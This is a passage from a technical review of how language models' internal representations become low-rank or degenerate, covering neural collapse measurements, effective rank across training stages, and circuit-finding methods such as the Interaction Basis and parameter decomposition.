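Approximate collapse is still possible, and Wu and Papyan found signs of it in 230 models with 3.4 to 205 million parameters. The models had widths from 64 to 1,024 and between 1 and 12 layers. They trained with a weight decay of 0.0005 or 0.1 for 1, 3 or 10 passes through TinyStories, which contains 29,233 different tokens.

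For each pair of tokens a and b, they compared the variance σ² of the embeddings around each token's mean μ with the distance between the two means:

(σ_a² + σ_b²) / (2‖μ_a − μ_b‖⁴)

The usual version of this measure uses a square, but Wu and Papyan used a fourth power to give more weight to pairs that are hard to tell apart. The average over all pairs fell steeply as models grew, more with width than with depth, and fell further with longer training and stronger weight decay. The model's prediction also agreed more often with the nearest token mean.

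The results for angles were mixed. The cosines between token means varied more in larger models, so the means were further from a simplex frame. But the means were also spread more evenly over a sphere, which is a looser property. The output weights were no better aligned with the token means in larger models.

Since an even spread over a sphere uses every dimension, this form of collapse would *raise* the rank of the token means.

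Models that scored better on most of these measures also predicted new text better. To test whether model size alone explained this, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of a two-layer model that differed only in the order of the training data. Agreement with the nearest mean and evenness of spread each accounted for about 49 per cent of the differences in validation loss, and the variance measure accounted for 19 per cent. The copies were small and trained for only one pass through the data, so the result may not extend to larger or longer-trained models.

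The fourth power makes the main trend hard to interpret. Doubling every embedding leaves the geometry unchanged but divides the measure by four. Wu and Papyan report that the token means grow longer with width and training, which lowers the measure even if the clusters become no tighter. If squared lengths grow in proportion to width, increasing the width from 64 to 1,024 would by itself reduce the measure 16-fold.

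*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) describes this problem in an earlier version of the same work. In that version, the measure improved 145-fold from the smallest to the largest model in Pythia, a family of open language models, but a factor of 64 came from the difference in width alone. With the usual, scale-free version of the measure, the trend was flat or slightly reversed.

### Where the variance lies

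To avoid such effects, Abrahao divides the total variance into shares, which do not depend on the scale of the embeddings. The method groups tokens with similar means into ten categories and splits the variance into three parts:

- variation among contexts followed by the same token
- differences between the means of tokens in the same category
- differences between the means of the categories

Abrahao measured activations from one layer before the last in 14 language models as they processed text from Wikipedia. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and had 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

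| Model | Within a token | Between tokens in a category | Between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 82.5% | 8.8% | 8.7% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 88.5% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 Small | 90.5% | 5.1% | 4.3% |
| GPT-2 XL | 68.8% | 3.6% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 84.7% | 7.9% | 7.4% |

In 13 of the models, variation among a token's contexts made up 79 to 91 per cent of the variance. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose share was 69 per cent and whose category means lie almost on one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and hardly changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens from about 500 common ones to more than 24,000. For comparison, Rangamani and colleagues counted a layer of an image classifier as collapsed when variation within classes fell below about 20 per cent.

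This is strong evidence that ordinary language models are far from collapsing onto token means. It does not rule out the smaller changes that Wu and Papyan observed, because they studied simpler text and weighted every pair of tokens equally, whereas Abrahao's shares give common tokens more weight.

Abrahao also shows that a popular test for a simplex frame is uninformative. The test subtracts the overall mean from the class means and checks whether their average cosine is close to −1/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. But the earlier calculation for a simplex frame also applies to *any* K centred vectors of equal length, so their average cosine is always exactly −1/(K − 1). For example, two vectors equal to (1, 0) and two equal to (−1, 0) all lie on a single line. Two of the six pairs have a cosine of 1 and four have a cosine of −1, so the average is −1/3, the same as for a simplex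 frame of four. A simplex frame requires every pair to have this cosine, so a valid test has to measure how much the cosines vary, as Wu and Papyan also did.

In theory, weight decay should make the arrangement of categories irregular. It penalises the output weights of every token, so it counts a component shared by 300 tokens 300 times. Abrahao proves that with two categories, the best average output vectors have lengths inversely proportional to the number of tokens in each category. A category of 100 tokens would therefore have a vector three times as long as a category of 300. The proof assumes that the tokens in a category are equally common and that context does not affect the choice among them. In trained models, larger categories tended to have shorter vectors in all 24 comparisons, but the fitted slopes imply a ratio of only 1.03 to 1.49 for categories of 100 and 300 tokens.

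### The information floor

In real text, context affects the choice among tokens in a category, and Abrahao proves that this prevents a category of two tokens from collapsing. Call the tokens a and b, and let u be the difference between their output weight vectors. For a context with embedding h, the log-odds of a against b are u·h. Let q be the corresponding probability of a, given that the next token is a or b, and let q̄ be the average of q over contexts. The information I that context provides about the choice is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from q̄, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. I is zero only if every context gives the same odds.

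The proof combines three inequalities. The divergence is at most (q − q̄)²/(q̄(1 − q̄)), so the variance of q is at least q̄(1 − q̄)I. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as its log-odds, so the variance of u·h is at least 16 times the variance of q. And the variance of u·h is at most ‖u‖² times D, the total variance of the category's embeddings. Together they give

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / ‖u‖²

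Suppose two contexts are equally common, and token a has a probability of 90 per cent in one and 10 per cent in the other. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37 and D must be at least 1.47/‖u‖². The log-odds of 2.20 and −2.20 require a variance of 4.83/‖u‖², so this lower bound holds but is loose.

For larger categories, the floor is a conjecture, and Abrahao expects it to be far weaker. For a category of 500 tokens, the constant would be roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times smaller than for a category of two.

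The floor applies to categories, not to individual tokens. If context always determined the choice between a and b, the contexts of each token could collapse to a single point, and the distance between the two points would supply all the required variance. The floor also limits the absolute variance rather than its share of the total, since doubling u divides the floor by four. It therefore doesn't explain why 79 to 91 per cent of the variance lies *within* tokens.

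A more likely explanation is that an embedding has to determine the probabilities of all tokens, not only the one that comes next. Two contexts followed by "the" may differ in which other words could have followed, and the model needs different embeddings to give those words different probabilities.

Abrahao then found that token means are more spread out within categories where context is more informative. The correlation was positive in all 16 combinations of four models and four ways of forming categories, while the total variance in a category showed no consistent relationship with how informative context was. This makes sense because contexts are informative exactly when they differ between a and b, which moves the two means apart. In the example above, 64 per cent of the variance in log-odds lies between the two tokens' means.

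Abrahao checked that this was not just a result of computing both quantities from the same model. With categories based on parts of speech, information estimated from one model predicted the spread in another for all 12 ordered pairs of models. The inequality for u·h also held for all 286 token pairs Abrahao examined, but this check is less useful because the inequality is a theorem about these quantities and could not have failed.

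### Categories during training

The share of variance between categories is similar in finished models of different sizes, but it changes a lot during training. In the Pythia models, Abrahao found that it started at about 3 per cent and jumped between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21 per cent within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6 per cent between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes, it later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. It recovered only slightly in the 6.9-billion-parameter model and kept declining in the one-billion-parameter model, which Abrahao could not explain.

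A model from another family, OLMo-2 with one billion parameters, followed a similar course:

| Training tokens | Variance between categories |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Abrahao set four criteria for this replication in advance, and the results met three. The fourth required the scale-free ratio of within-category variance to distance to worsen by a factor of 1.3 after its early best value, but the ratio worsened by a factor of only 1.21. The categories came from the finished model, which could exaggerate the late recovery, but categories based on parts of speech gave the same pattern, with a peak of 12.8 per cent, a low of 5.0 and a recovery to 8.4.

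So these models come closest to collapsing onto categories within the first few billion tokens, whereas image classifiers collapse at the end of training.

### Collapse in synthetic languages

Language models trained on small artificial languages end training more like image classifiers do. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three such languages. In the simplest, each of 800 inputs combines one of two colours, one of four shapes and a unique identification number. The model has to predict one of eight labels, such as "red circle". The labels don't indicate that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

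Zhao and colleagues compared the Gram matrix of the input embeddings with two ideal versions, one where similarity depends on how many attributes two inputs share and one where it depends only on the label, as in neural collapse. After about 30 passes through the data, the embeddings closely matched the version based on shared attributes. By 10,000 passes, they had moved most of the way to a simplex frame, especially in larger models.

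In this language, collapse removes variation within classes but spreads the class means over more dimensions. If each class mean is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, the centred means span four dimensions, one for the two colours and three for the four shapes. After collapse, the eight means form a simplex frame, which spans seven dimensions.

Of the other two languages, one has a simple sentence grammar with unequal classes and the other has a grammar with nested phrases. In both, structure based on meaning also appeared early and then weakened without disappearing completely. In the nested grammar, models with a width of only 8 or 16 kept more of it.

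Zhao and colleagues reproduced the sequence in a model without attention, which adds up one vector per input token and scales the sum to length one. They prove that the first gradient step moves the embeddings towards the attribute structure, under assumptions about the starting weights, and that every global minimum is a simplex frame. Without the scaling, the model keeps the attribute structure, so collapse depends on the architecture even in a model this simple.

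Several differences could explain why Pythia and OLMo-2 end differently from the small models in the synthetic experiments. In those experiments, each input has only one possible label, and there are at least as many dimensions as classes, which the theory assumes. Ordinary language modelling violates both conditions. The small models were also trained on the same examples up to 10,000 times, while language models are trained on most of their text once or a few times.

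Whether a language model collapses may depend most on how often it trains on the same text. Zhao and colleagues point out that long contexts almost never recur, so nearly every context in real text appears with a single next token. But a unique context can still have several plausible continuations. A model can push the probability of the one in the text towards 100 per cent only by memorising it, which takes repeated training. On fresh text, the model does best by predicting the actual probabilities, and embeddings that express these cannot collapse. Zhao and colleagues describe training on fresh data as an open question, and nobody has yet varied repetition, ambiguity and width separately in one experiment.

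### From variance shares to rank

These shares do not measure how many dimensions the embeddings use, so a model can be far from collapse and still have low-rank embeddings. Suppose a layer has 768 dimensions and 85 per cent of the variance lies within tokens. If that 85 per cent lies along one direction and the remaining 15 per cent spreads evenly over the others, the effective rank, computed from eigenvalues, is about 4. If the 15 per cent lies along one direction and the 85 per cent spreads evenly over the others, the effective rank is about 430.

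In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) fed about 15,000 passages of web text to versions of OLMo-2 and Pythia models saved during training. They used eigenvalues to compute the effective rank of the embeddings at the last token of each passage. The effective rank fell sharply while the learning rate was still increasing, when the models' output was repetitive. It then grew two- to threefold before declining again, though in the seven-billion-parameter OLMo-2 it rose once more later in training.

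Early in training, effective rank falls at roughly the same time as Abrahao's category share peaks, which would be consistent with a few broad distinctions dominating the embeddings. The match is only suggestive, because Abrahao has not yet compared the two measurements on the same saved models.

To explain the three stages, Li and colleagues analysed a small linear classifier trained with cross-entropy. As in the theory of gradient descent with two factors, each singular value grows at a rate proportional to its size. Common classes separate first, and the effective rank then rises as the model becomes more confident about them. The model later starts to separate the rare classes, mostly along directions that are already strong, which lowers the effective rank. This final decline disappeared when all classes were equally common, when the model had nearly as many dimensions as classes, or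 when squared error replaced cross-entropy. Unequal token frequencies and a narrow embedding could therefore produce a low-rank bias specific to language models, but the evidence comes from a model with only a few classes.

A low effective rank does not mean that the model can do without the weaker directions. Li and colleagues removed the 50 strongest principal components of the embeddings, or kept only those 50, and tested the models on SciQ, a set of science questions with four possible answers:

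| Model | All components | Top 50 removed | Only top 50 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 83.8% | 83.5% | 31.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.6% | 90.6% | 32.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 97.0% | 97.0% | 30.8% |

Guessing would give 25 per cent accuracy. The strongest directions were almost useless on their own for this task, and removing them hardly affected performance. The output weights attached to the weaker directions therefore cannot take arbitrary values, even though those directions add little to the variance.

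### Rank after pretraining

Training after the main phase can raise or lower the effective rank. Li and colleagues tracked it in Tülu 3.1, a version of Llama-3.1-8B, through three further stages. It rose during fine-tuning on example answers and again during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, then fell during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions.

Li and colleagues connect the fall in rank to less varied output. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition mathematics problems within 16 attempts than before, but fewer within 256. The result comes from one model and one sequence of training stages, so it does not show that the lower rank caused the loss of variety.

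### Weight decay and the output matrix

In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small OLMo-type models with varied training settings. The models had 4 to 75 million parameters outside the token embeddings and were trained on 8 to 128 billion tokens. Most of the analysis concerns the output matrix, which has one row of weights per token in the vocabulary. The effective rank of this matrix varied widely between models. The effective rank of the final embeddings was much higher and changed little with the settings, so a low-rank output matrix is not evidence of low-rank embeddings.

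Smaller batches lowered the effective rank of the output matrix, as the bound from Galanti and colleagues suggests. But stronger weight decay raised it, contrary to both that bound and the usual effect of weight decay on a product of matrices. Kulkarni and colleagues attribute both results to unequal token frequencies. In small batches, common tokens dominate the gradient and push many rows in similar directions, while weight decay limits growth in those directions. Normalisation may also contribute, because it fixes the scale of the activations just before the output matrix. Weight decay then acts more as it would on a single matrix, where it does not favour low rank.

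Kulkarni and colleagues also tested an earlier claim that low rank harms small models late in training. In Pythia-14M, the effective rank of the output matrix drops abruptly near the end of training, while the loss rises. They trained an OLMo model with the same configuration, except for how its attention layers were arranged, and saw neither the drop in rank nor the rise in loss. Another version, trained with small batches on less text, ended with a much lower effective rank, but its loss did not rise.

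## Whether these pressures explain the degeneracy that circuit-finding methods use

Most of the language-model measurements above come from the last hidden layer or the output matrix, but methods for finding circuits have to work across the whole network. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one recognisable piece of its computation, such as telling animals from vehicles. It consists of features, which are directions in activation space that represent something, and the connections between them.

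Free weights make circuits harder to find, but they also let us simplify the network. In the three-neuron example from the start, choosing the weights (3, 6, 0) instead of (2, 5, 1) removes a connection. Bushnaq and colleagues extend this to whole ReLU networks in their paper on degeneracy. For every free direction that comes from dependent activations, they can describe the network so that one more pair of features in neighbouring layers does not interact.

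### How the Interaction Basis works

The practical version of this idea is the Interaction Basis, a new set of coordinates for each layer that leaves out directions with no variance or no influence on the output. In a companion paper, Bushnaq and colleagues tested the Local Interaction Basis, which looks at each layer's influence on the next layer instead of on the output. It costs less to compute and gave similar results. It has four steps:

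1. Record the layer's activations on a data set, subtract their mean, and rotate the coordinates so that the principal components become the axes.
2. Drop the components with almost no variance and divide each of the others by its standard deviation.
3. For every input, compute the Jacobian of the next layer's new coordinates with respect to this layer's. Stack all these Jacobians into one tall matrix and rotate the coordinates again, to its right singular vectors.
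4. Drop the directions with a singular value of almost zero and multiply each of the others by its singular value.

The third step needs the next layer's new coordinates, so the procedure starts at the output, where it uses plain principal components, and works backwards. The complete change of coordinates is

f̂ = Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (f − mean of f)

where U and D hold the principal directions and their variances, and V and Λ hold the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of JᵀJ, with J the Jacobian.

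Suppose a layer has three independent directions with standard deviations 10, 1 and 0, and the next layer is a single linear neuron with weights 0.01, 3 and 7. The second step drops the third direction and rescales the other two, which turns their weights into 0.1 and 3, the entries of the Jacobian. The Jacobian has only one nonzero singular value, 3.002, with singular vector (0.033, 0.999), so the method keeps one feature, which equals the neuron's value up to a constant. The last step discards almost exactly the direction with the largest variance, which principal component analysis alone would have ranked first.

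In a deep linear network, each feature in the new coordinates connects to only one feature in the next layer. This has not been proved for nonlinear networks. The derivation of the Interaction Basis also assumes that activations and Jacobians vary independently and that the free directions of different layers can be treated separately.

To measure the connection between two features, Bushnaq and colleagues scale the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, average the derivative along the way, and multiply that average by the feature's value. They then take the root mean square of the result over the data. Finally, they use an algorithm to group strongly connected features into modules, which they hope correspond to circuits.

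Their reason for expecting modules also comes from degeneracy. If the loss is w₁²w₂², either weight can change freely while the other is zero, but moving both away from zero raises the loss, so the pair has one free direction instead of two. Free directions in modules that do not interact can't limit each other this way, so a modular network has more freedom in its weights, all else being equal.

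### Results on small networks and language models

In 2024, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the new coordinates with ordinary principal components, beginning with five small transformers that add two numbers modulo 113 with perfect accuracy. Such networks solve the task with sines and cosines of a few frequencies. Across the five networks, they found 14 principal components in the activations between the attention layer and the MLP that seemed to have no influence on later layers, but only 3 such features in the new coordinates.

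To compare how many connections each description needs, they removed the weakest ones for as long as accuracy stayed above 99.9 per cent. The new coordinates needed fewer connections across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the MLP they needed fewer in three and more in two. The features were hardly cleaner in the new coordinates. Among the ten most important features per layer, 74 in the new coordinates and 68 principal components followed a single frequency almost exactly, and one network accounts for the whole difference.

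The results were clearer for five networks trained on CIFAR-10, each with two hidden layers of 60 neurons. The new coordinates needed fewer connections between every pair of layers in every network. About 25 connections per pair of layers kept accuracy within 0.1 percentage points, although two layers of 60 neurons have 3,600 possible connections. In each layer, a single direction accounted for almost all of the separation between animals and vehicles, whereas principal components spread it over several directions. When the researchers set this direction to its average for the correct group, accuracy rose from 47.6 to 54.6 per cent. This isn't an ordinary improvement, because the intervention gives the network part of the answer, but it confirms that the direction separates animals from vehicles.

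In GPT-2 small, 80 to 95 per cent of the connections in either set of coordinates could be removed before the loss rose by 0.1. The new coordinates had a slight, noisy advantage, mostly in MLP layers and some early attention layers. A word's position in the text explained about 97 per cent of the variance in four features. A random sample of the other features was hard to interpret, and principal components were no easier or harder.

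TinyStories-1M, a model with a width of only 64, needed fewer connections in the new coordinates in all its attention and MLP layers. The researchers computed its Jacobians from 50,000 text sequences but used 500 for GPT-2 small, so too little data for GPT-2 small may explain part of the difference between the models. They did not repeat the GPT-2 small test with more data because they judged that even removing 90 per cent of the connections instead of 80 would not make the model understandable.

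This failure is weak evidence about how many weights in language models are free, because the tests mainly compare two ways of rotating the principal components. The method's default threshold is so low that it keeps almost all of them.

### The preference for degenerate solutions

In the papers on the Interaction Basis, Bushnaq and colleagues appeal to singular learning theory rather than tracing low-dimensional activations to depth, weight decay or neural collapse. According to this theory, learning favours solutions with a low learning coefficient, meaning those with many free weights.

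The theory concerns a Bayesian learner, which starts from a probability distribution over weight settings and updates it with each example. After n examples, the probability of a setting is proportional to its starting probability times e^(−nL), where L is its average loss. Most of the probability around a solution therefore lies where the loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of this region scales as n^(−λ), where λ is the learning coefficient.

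This preference is strong. If one more linear dependence holds among the activations that feed a layer of 512 neurons, 512 more weights are free and λ falls by 256. With 50,000 examples, the volume around the solution grows by a factor of 50,000²⁵⁶, or about 10¹²⁰³. A competing solution without the dependence would need a loss about 0.055 lower per example to be equally probable.

But gradient descent does not sample from this distribution. The argument resembles Huh and colleagues' argument that low-rank solutions occupy more of weight space, and it has the same gap, because training does not necessarily reach a large region. Bushnaq and colleagues note that the predictions apply directly only at the global minimum of the loss.

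Weight decay can reverse the argument. In Garrod and Keating's dimension count, which favours *higher* rank, decay holds every unused weight at zero, so these weights add no freedom. Singular learning theory, when applied to the outputs alone, counts unused weights as free, and there are most of them at low rank. The two counts therefore measure different things, and for a network trained with decay, the second omits the decay penalty, which is part of what training minimises.

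Even where the theory applies, it predicts only that low-dimensional activations will be common, because they free many weights. The other explanations describe how training could produce these activations, through the growth of singular values under gradient flow and the factorisation penalty under weight decay.

### Which layers the explanations reach

The number of weights that neural collapse frees depends heavily on which layer collapses. In the earlier example with ten classes and 512 neurons, collapse in the last hidden layer frees 5,020 directions in the output weights, leaving biases aside. If the layer before it also has 512 neurons, its collapse frees 257,024 of the 262,144 directions in the weight matrix between the two layers, about 51 times as many. The late layers that Rangamani and colleagues counted as collapsed could therefore contain far more free weights than the output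 layer, but their variation within classes, which was up to 20 per cent, may be too large for those weights to be free.

The networks in which the Local Interaction Basis worked do not look like collapsed classifiers. Collapse requires a network to classify all its training examples correctly, and the CIFAR-10 networks, with 60 neurons per layer, probably could not do this. They got fewer than half of the test images right.

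The networks for modular addition did reach perfect accuracy, and they have 113 classes, so a simplex frame would take up 112 of their 128 dimensions. The simplest of the five relies mainly on three frequencies, each of which needs one dimension for a cosine and one for a sine, so it uses about six dimensions. For a single frequency, the 113 answers lie evenly around a circle, like the class means that Garrod and colleagues derive for very deep linear networks. But these transformers have only one block, so depth is an unlikely cause. The arithmetic itself is periodic, and weight decay may have removed whatever the solution didn't need.

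Bushnaq and colleagues analysed GPT-2 small's activations at several points within each block, far from the output, where final-layer collapse could not create the degeneracy. The residual stream at such points uses nearly all its dimensions. In a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues found that every singular value of the residual stream exceeded one hundredth of the largest. Some of the smallest directions might still count as free at a given tolerance ε, but none is close to completely unused.

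### Data, initialisation and architecture

Some directions stay empty for reasons other than a bias in training. The simplest is that the data do not fill the space. The modular addition networks have 114 input tokens and three positions, so their embedding layer can use at most 117 of its 128 dimensions, whether or not the network is trained. In images of handwritten digits, the corner pixels are always black, so every first-layer neuron has one weight per corner pixel that can change without affecting the network's output on these images.

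Data affects effective rank in large models too. Wang and colleagues measured the residual stream in a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, and found an effective rank of 3,140 on varied Chinese text and 2,000 on code from GitHub. The weights were the same, so the difference must come from the text. A count of free weights therefore depends on the data set as well as the model, and circuits found on a narrow data set may be simple partly because the data is narrow.

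Random starting weights are another cause of low rank. Plain random networks lose rank with depth, as described earlier, and *Batch Normalization Provably Avoids Rank Collapse for Randomly Initialised Deep Networks* (2020) proves that linear networks with residual connections do too, unless the layers' contribution shrinks as the network gets deeper. This effect can be weak at ordinary depths. If the ratio between two singular values grows by 1 per cent per layer, it grows by 27 per cent over 24 layers, but more than 20,000-fold over 1,000. Batch normalisation prevents rank collapse at any depth. With it, the number of dimensions a linear network uses grows at least as fast as the square root of the width, under some technical conditions. Transformers usually normalise each activation vector separately, which the theorem does not cover.

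The same study found that SGD largely preserves the rank a network starts with, so low rank after training can be left over from initialisation. Huh and colleagues, by contrast, saw shallow linear networks start at low rank and rise to a higher one. Both results could hold, because very low rank also obstructs training. When all embeddings lie on one line, the gradients for the output weights point in the same direction for every input, and the network can't learn to tell inputs apart. On Fashion MNIST, plain networks with more than about ten layers hardly learned, but a short preliminary stage that raised their rank let them learn.

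Architecture can also make directions irrelevant to the output even when activations vary along them. A network with 10 outputs has an output matrix of rank at most 10, so at least 502 of the 512 directions in its last hidden layer cannot affect the output. The Local Interaction Basis drops these directions even in an untrained network. Bushnaq and colleagues call this advantage over principal components trivial in some sense, since one could apply principal components after the output matrix. They give more weight to the 14 irrelevant components in the middle of the addition networks, where no linear projection follows immediately.

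### Attention outputs in transformers

Wang and colleagues, who found that attention outputs have a lower effective rank than the residual stream, also trained sparse autoencoders on both. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that reconstructs each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers treat the dictionary's entries as candidate features, but many entries never become active. Here are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions, with dictionaries of 32,768 entries and 32 entries active at a time:

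| Layer | Effective rank, attention output | Effective rank, residual stream | Unused entries, attention output | Unused entries, residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2,351 | 3,664 | 90.3% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 2,506 | 3,611 | 79.9% | 45.7% |
| 23 | 2,654 | 3,634 | 70.5% | 0.3% |

Lower rank is associated with more unused entries, but rank can't be the whole explanation. The three residual streams have almost the same effective rank, but their shares of unused entries range from 0.3 to 45.7 per cent. For the attention output of layer 15, allowing 128 active entries instead of 32 cut the share of unused entries to 25.6 per cent with the same activations.

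An intervention by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They started the dictionary's directions inside the subspace where the attention output varies most. With 50 active entries, the number of unused entries in layer 15 fell from about 16,100 to 4, and the reconstruction improved slightly. Starting in a random subspace of the same size made the results worse, so the benefit comes from matching the subspace to the activations. In layer 7, the method still left about 5,300 entries unused. Wang and colleagues regard the causal mechanism as unresolved.

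The contrast between attention outputs and the residual stream also has exceptions. In a middle layer of Qwen3-4B, the attention output had a higher effective rank (1,122) than the residual stream (990).

To find where the low rank arises, they split the variance of the attention output along each direction e into two factors. If Z is the combined output of the attention heads and W_O the matrix that projects it into the residual stream, the output is ZW_O, and

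variance along e = (variance of Z along v) · ‖v‖², with v = W_O e

The second factor accounts for most of the decline in the weakest directions, so the projection matrix compresses the heads' outputs. Wang and colleagues suggest that the heads write into overlapping subspaces. The pattern appears in models with different position encodings, whether or not the heads share value matrices.

None of this identifies a pressure in training. Weight decay favours low rank in the value-projection product of each head, but in the OLMo-2 models that Han and colleagues trained, those products were close to full rank at the usual setting. Overlap between heads can lower the rank of their sum even if each head uses its full dimension.

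Random matrices could account for much of the effect. An untrained model with separate value matrices computes the attention output by multiplying the input by two random matrices. If the input varies equally in all directions and all heads attend to the same positions, the output has the effective rank of a product of two square Gaussian matrices, which is 67 per cent of the width. If the heads attend to unrelated positions, the value matrices spread the signal more evenly, and the effective rank rises towards 80 per cent, the figure for a single matrix. Wang and colleagues measured 515 of 768 dimensions in GPT-2, which is also 67 per cent, and 65 per cent in Pythia-2.8B. The smaller Pythia-160M had only 57 per cent.

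A similar calculation fits the MLP output. A random matrix with four times as many inputs as outputs has an effective rank of about 97 per cent of the number of outputs, and the figure for GPT-2's MLP output was 92 per cent. The agreement may be a coincidence, because training changes both the weights and the inputs. It's unclear how much of the low rank comes from training until someone measures untrained copies of these models.

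Low-rank attention outputs also don't free weights under the rule described at the start, which concerns the activations a weight matrix takes as input. No matrix takes the attention output alone as input. The model adds it to the residual stream, and later layers use the sum, which is nearly full rank. Overlap between heads does not in general free the weights inside the attention block either. Changes to different heads' value matrices would have to cancel on every input, which is impossible when the heads attend to different positions.

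### Superposition as an opposing pressure

All the pressures described so far favour using fewer dimensions, or at most as many as there are classes, but superposition favours using every available dimension. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving the features directions that are not quite perpendicular. This works if only a few features are active on any input, because the interference between them then stays small.

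The standard toy model has a layer of two neurons that must store five features and reconstruct them with a ReLU. A natural solution is to represent the features as five directions spaced evenly around a circle. If the features are equally common and independent, the activations vary equally along both dimensions, so the effective rank is 2, the highest possible.

The bound on cosines from the section on language models shows how strong this pressure is. With many more features than dimensions, the bound is about one over the number of dimensions, so confining the same features to half the dimensions doubles the minimum interference. A network with few features relative to its width gains nothing from the extra dimensions, so weight decay and the other pressures can reduce the number it uses. A language model may have more features than dimensions throughout, which would help explain why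 its residual stream uses nearly all of its dimensions.

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method, the Local Interaction Basis, failed on language models because of superposition. The method can return at most as many features as the layer has dimensions. If a layer of 768 neurons holds thousands of features, no rotation of its coordinates can separate them.

Superposition is hard to establish in practice because, as Wang and colleagues point out, sparse autoencoders assume it instead of testing it. Superposition could explain a residual stream that uses nearly all its dimensions, but so could 768 unrelated features or a lot of noise.

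### Dependent Jacobians and synchronised neurons

Dependent Jacobians can leave weights free to vary even if the incoming activations fill every dimension. Suppose the rest of the network depends on two linear neurons only through their sum. Adding any amount to a weight of one neuron and subtracting it from the corresponding weight of the other leaves the network's output unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues show that each such dependence frees one direction, at least to second order, for every neuron in the previous layer, whereas dependent activations free directions for neurons in the next layer.

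The pressures towards low-rank weights affect this kind of freedom indirectly. If a later weight matrix has low rank, it maps some directions of its input to zero, which makes the Jacobians dependent in the layer that supplies that input. But if there is a ReLU between the two, different neurons are on for different inputs, so Jacobians that have low rank on every single input can together span the whole space.

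A group of s ReLU neurons that switch on for the same inputs has up to s² free directions, instead of the s that any ReLU neurons have. For 512 neurons this gives:

| Firing patterns | Free directions |
|---|---|
| All 512 neurons different | 512 |
| Eight groups of 64 | 32,768 |
| All 512 neurons the same | 262,144 |

These numbers can't be added directly to the ones from low-dimensional activations. Once those are counted, a group adds only d² more directions, where d is the number of dimensions its preactivations span. If the incoming activations use ten dimensions, a group of 64 adds at most 100 directions rather than 4,096.

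Neural collapse makes shared firing patterns more likely. When all inputs from a class are represented by a single point at the input to a layer, a neuron's firing pattern is the set of classes that turn it on. Two classes allow only four patterns, so many neurons in a layer of 512 must fire together, but ten classes allow 1,024, so all 512 neurons could differ. The gradient noise that Chen and colleagues studied also synchronises neurons, because it makes their weights identical and they then switch on together.

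Attention heads have a similar freedom. If two heads always attend to the same positions, one can take over part of the other's work. With 64 dimensions per head, as in GPT-2 small, this frees 2 × 64² = 8,192 directions for each such pair if the value matrices have full rank. There is no obvious reason why depth and weight decay would produce such pairs.

### Weights that matter only for some inputs

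More recent methods instead use weight changes that leave the output the same on some inputs but not on others. A network may need certain weights to recall that the sky is blue, but those weights can change without affecting the output on inputs unrelated to the sky. Suppose a layer's activations span all 512 dimensions over the whole data set but only 100 on texts about one topic. Then the weights into the next 512 neurons have no free directions over the whole data set, but they have 412 × 512 = 210,944 free directions on that topic.

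Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, use this freedom in a method called attribution-based parameter decomposition. They split the network's complete list of weights into a sum of components, each as long as the original list, and train the components with three losses:

- The components must add up to the original weights.
- For each input, the few components with the most influence on the output must reproduce it without the others.
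- The matrices in the active components must have low rank.

The method estimates a component's influence using the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. A component can span several layers, and there can be more components than neurons.

In a toy model of superposition, the method found one component per stored feature. It also recovered the individual functions in a network that computes more functions than it has neurons, and in one that spreads each computation over several layers. Braun and colleagues have applied it only to toy models, because it takes a lot of compute and is sensitive to its settings. The components have low rank because of the third loss, so their rank is not evidence that the network's own weight matrices have low rank.

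Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (2025), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, decompose gradients instead of weights. For each input, they take the network's output on another, randomly chosen input as a reference, and compute how the difference between the two outputs responds to each weight. They then look for a set of directions in weight space, which they call subnetworks, such that a small share of the set can reconstruct each of these gradients. In their experiments, this share was 10 per cent on average. The method gave these results:

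| Network | Subnetworks | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | 5 | 19% |
| Linear combinations of ten inputs | 10 | 6.4% |
| Squares of five inputs | 5 | 32% |
| One attention block of TinyStories-8M | 100 | 40% |
| One convolutional block of MobileNetV3-small | 100 | 23% |

In the toy models, moving the weights along one subnetwork mainly changed the outputs that depend on that subnetwork. Many of the language model's subnetworks matched recognisable patterns, such as predicting "you" after "Thank". The image classifier had a lower error, but its subnetworks were harder to interpret and 40 per cent of them were never used. Chrisman and colleagues describe these tests as preliminary, with little tuning.

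They also built a network whose circuits each combine five inputs and so should have rank 5. Subnetworks limited to rank 1 represented it almost as well. A good fit with low-rank subnetworks is therefore weak evidence that the underlying computation has low rank.

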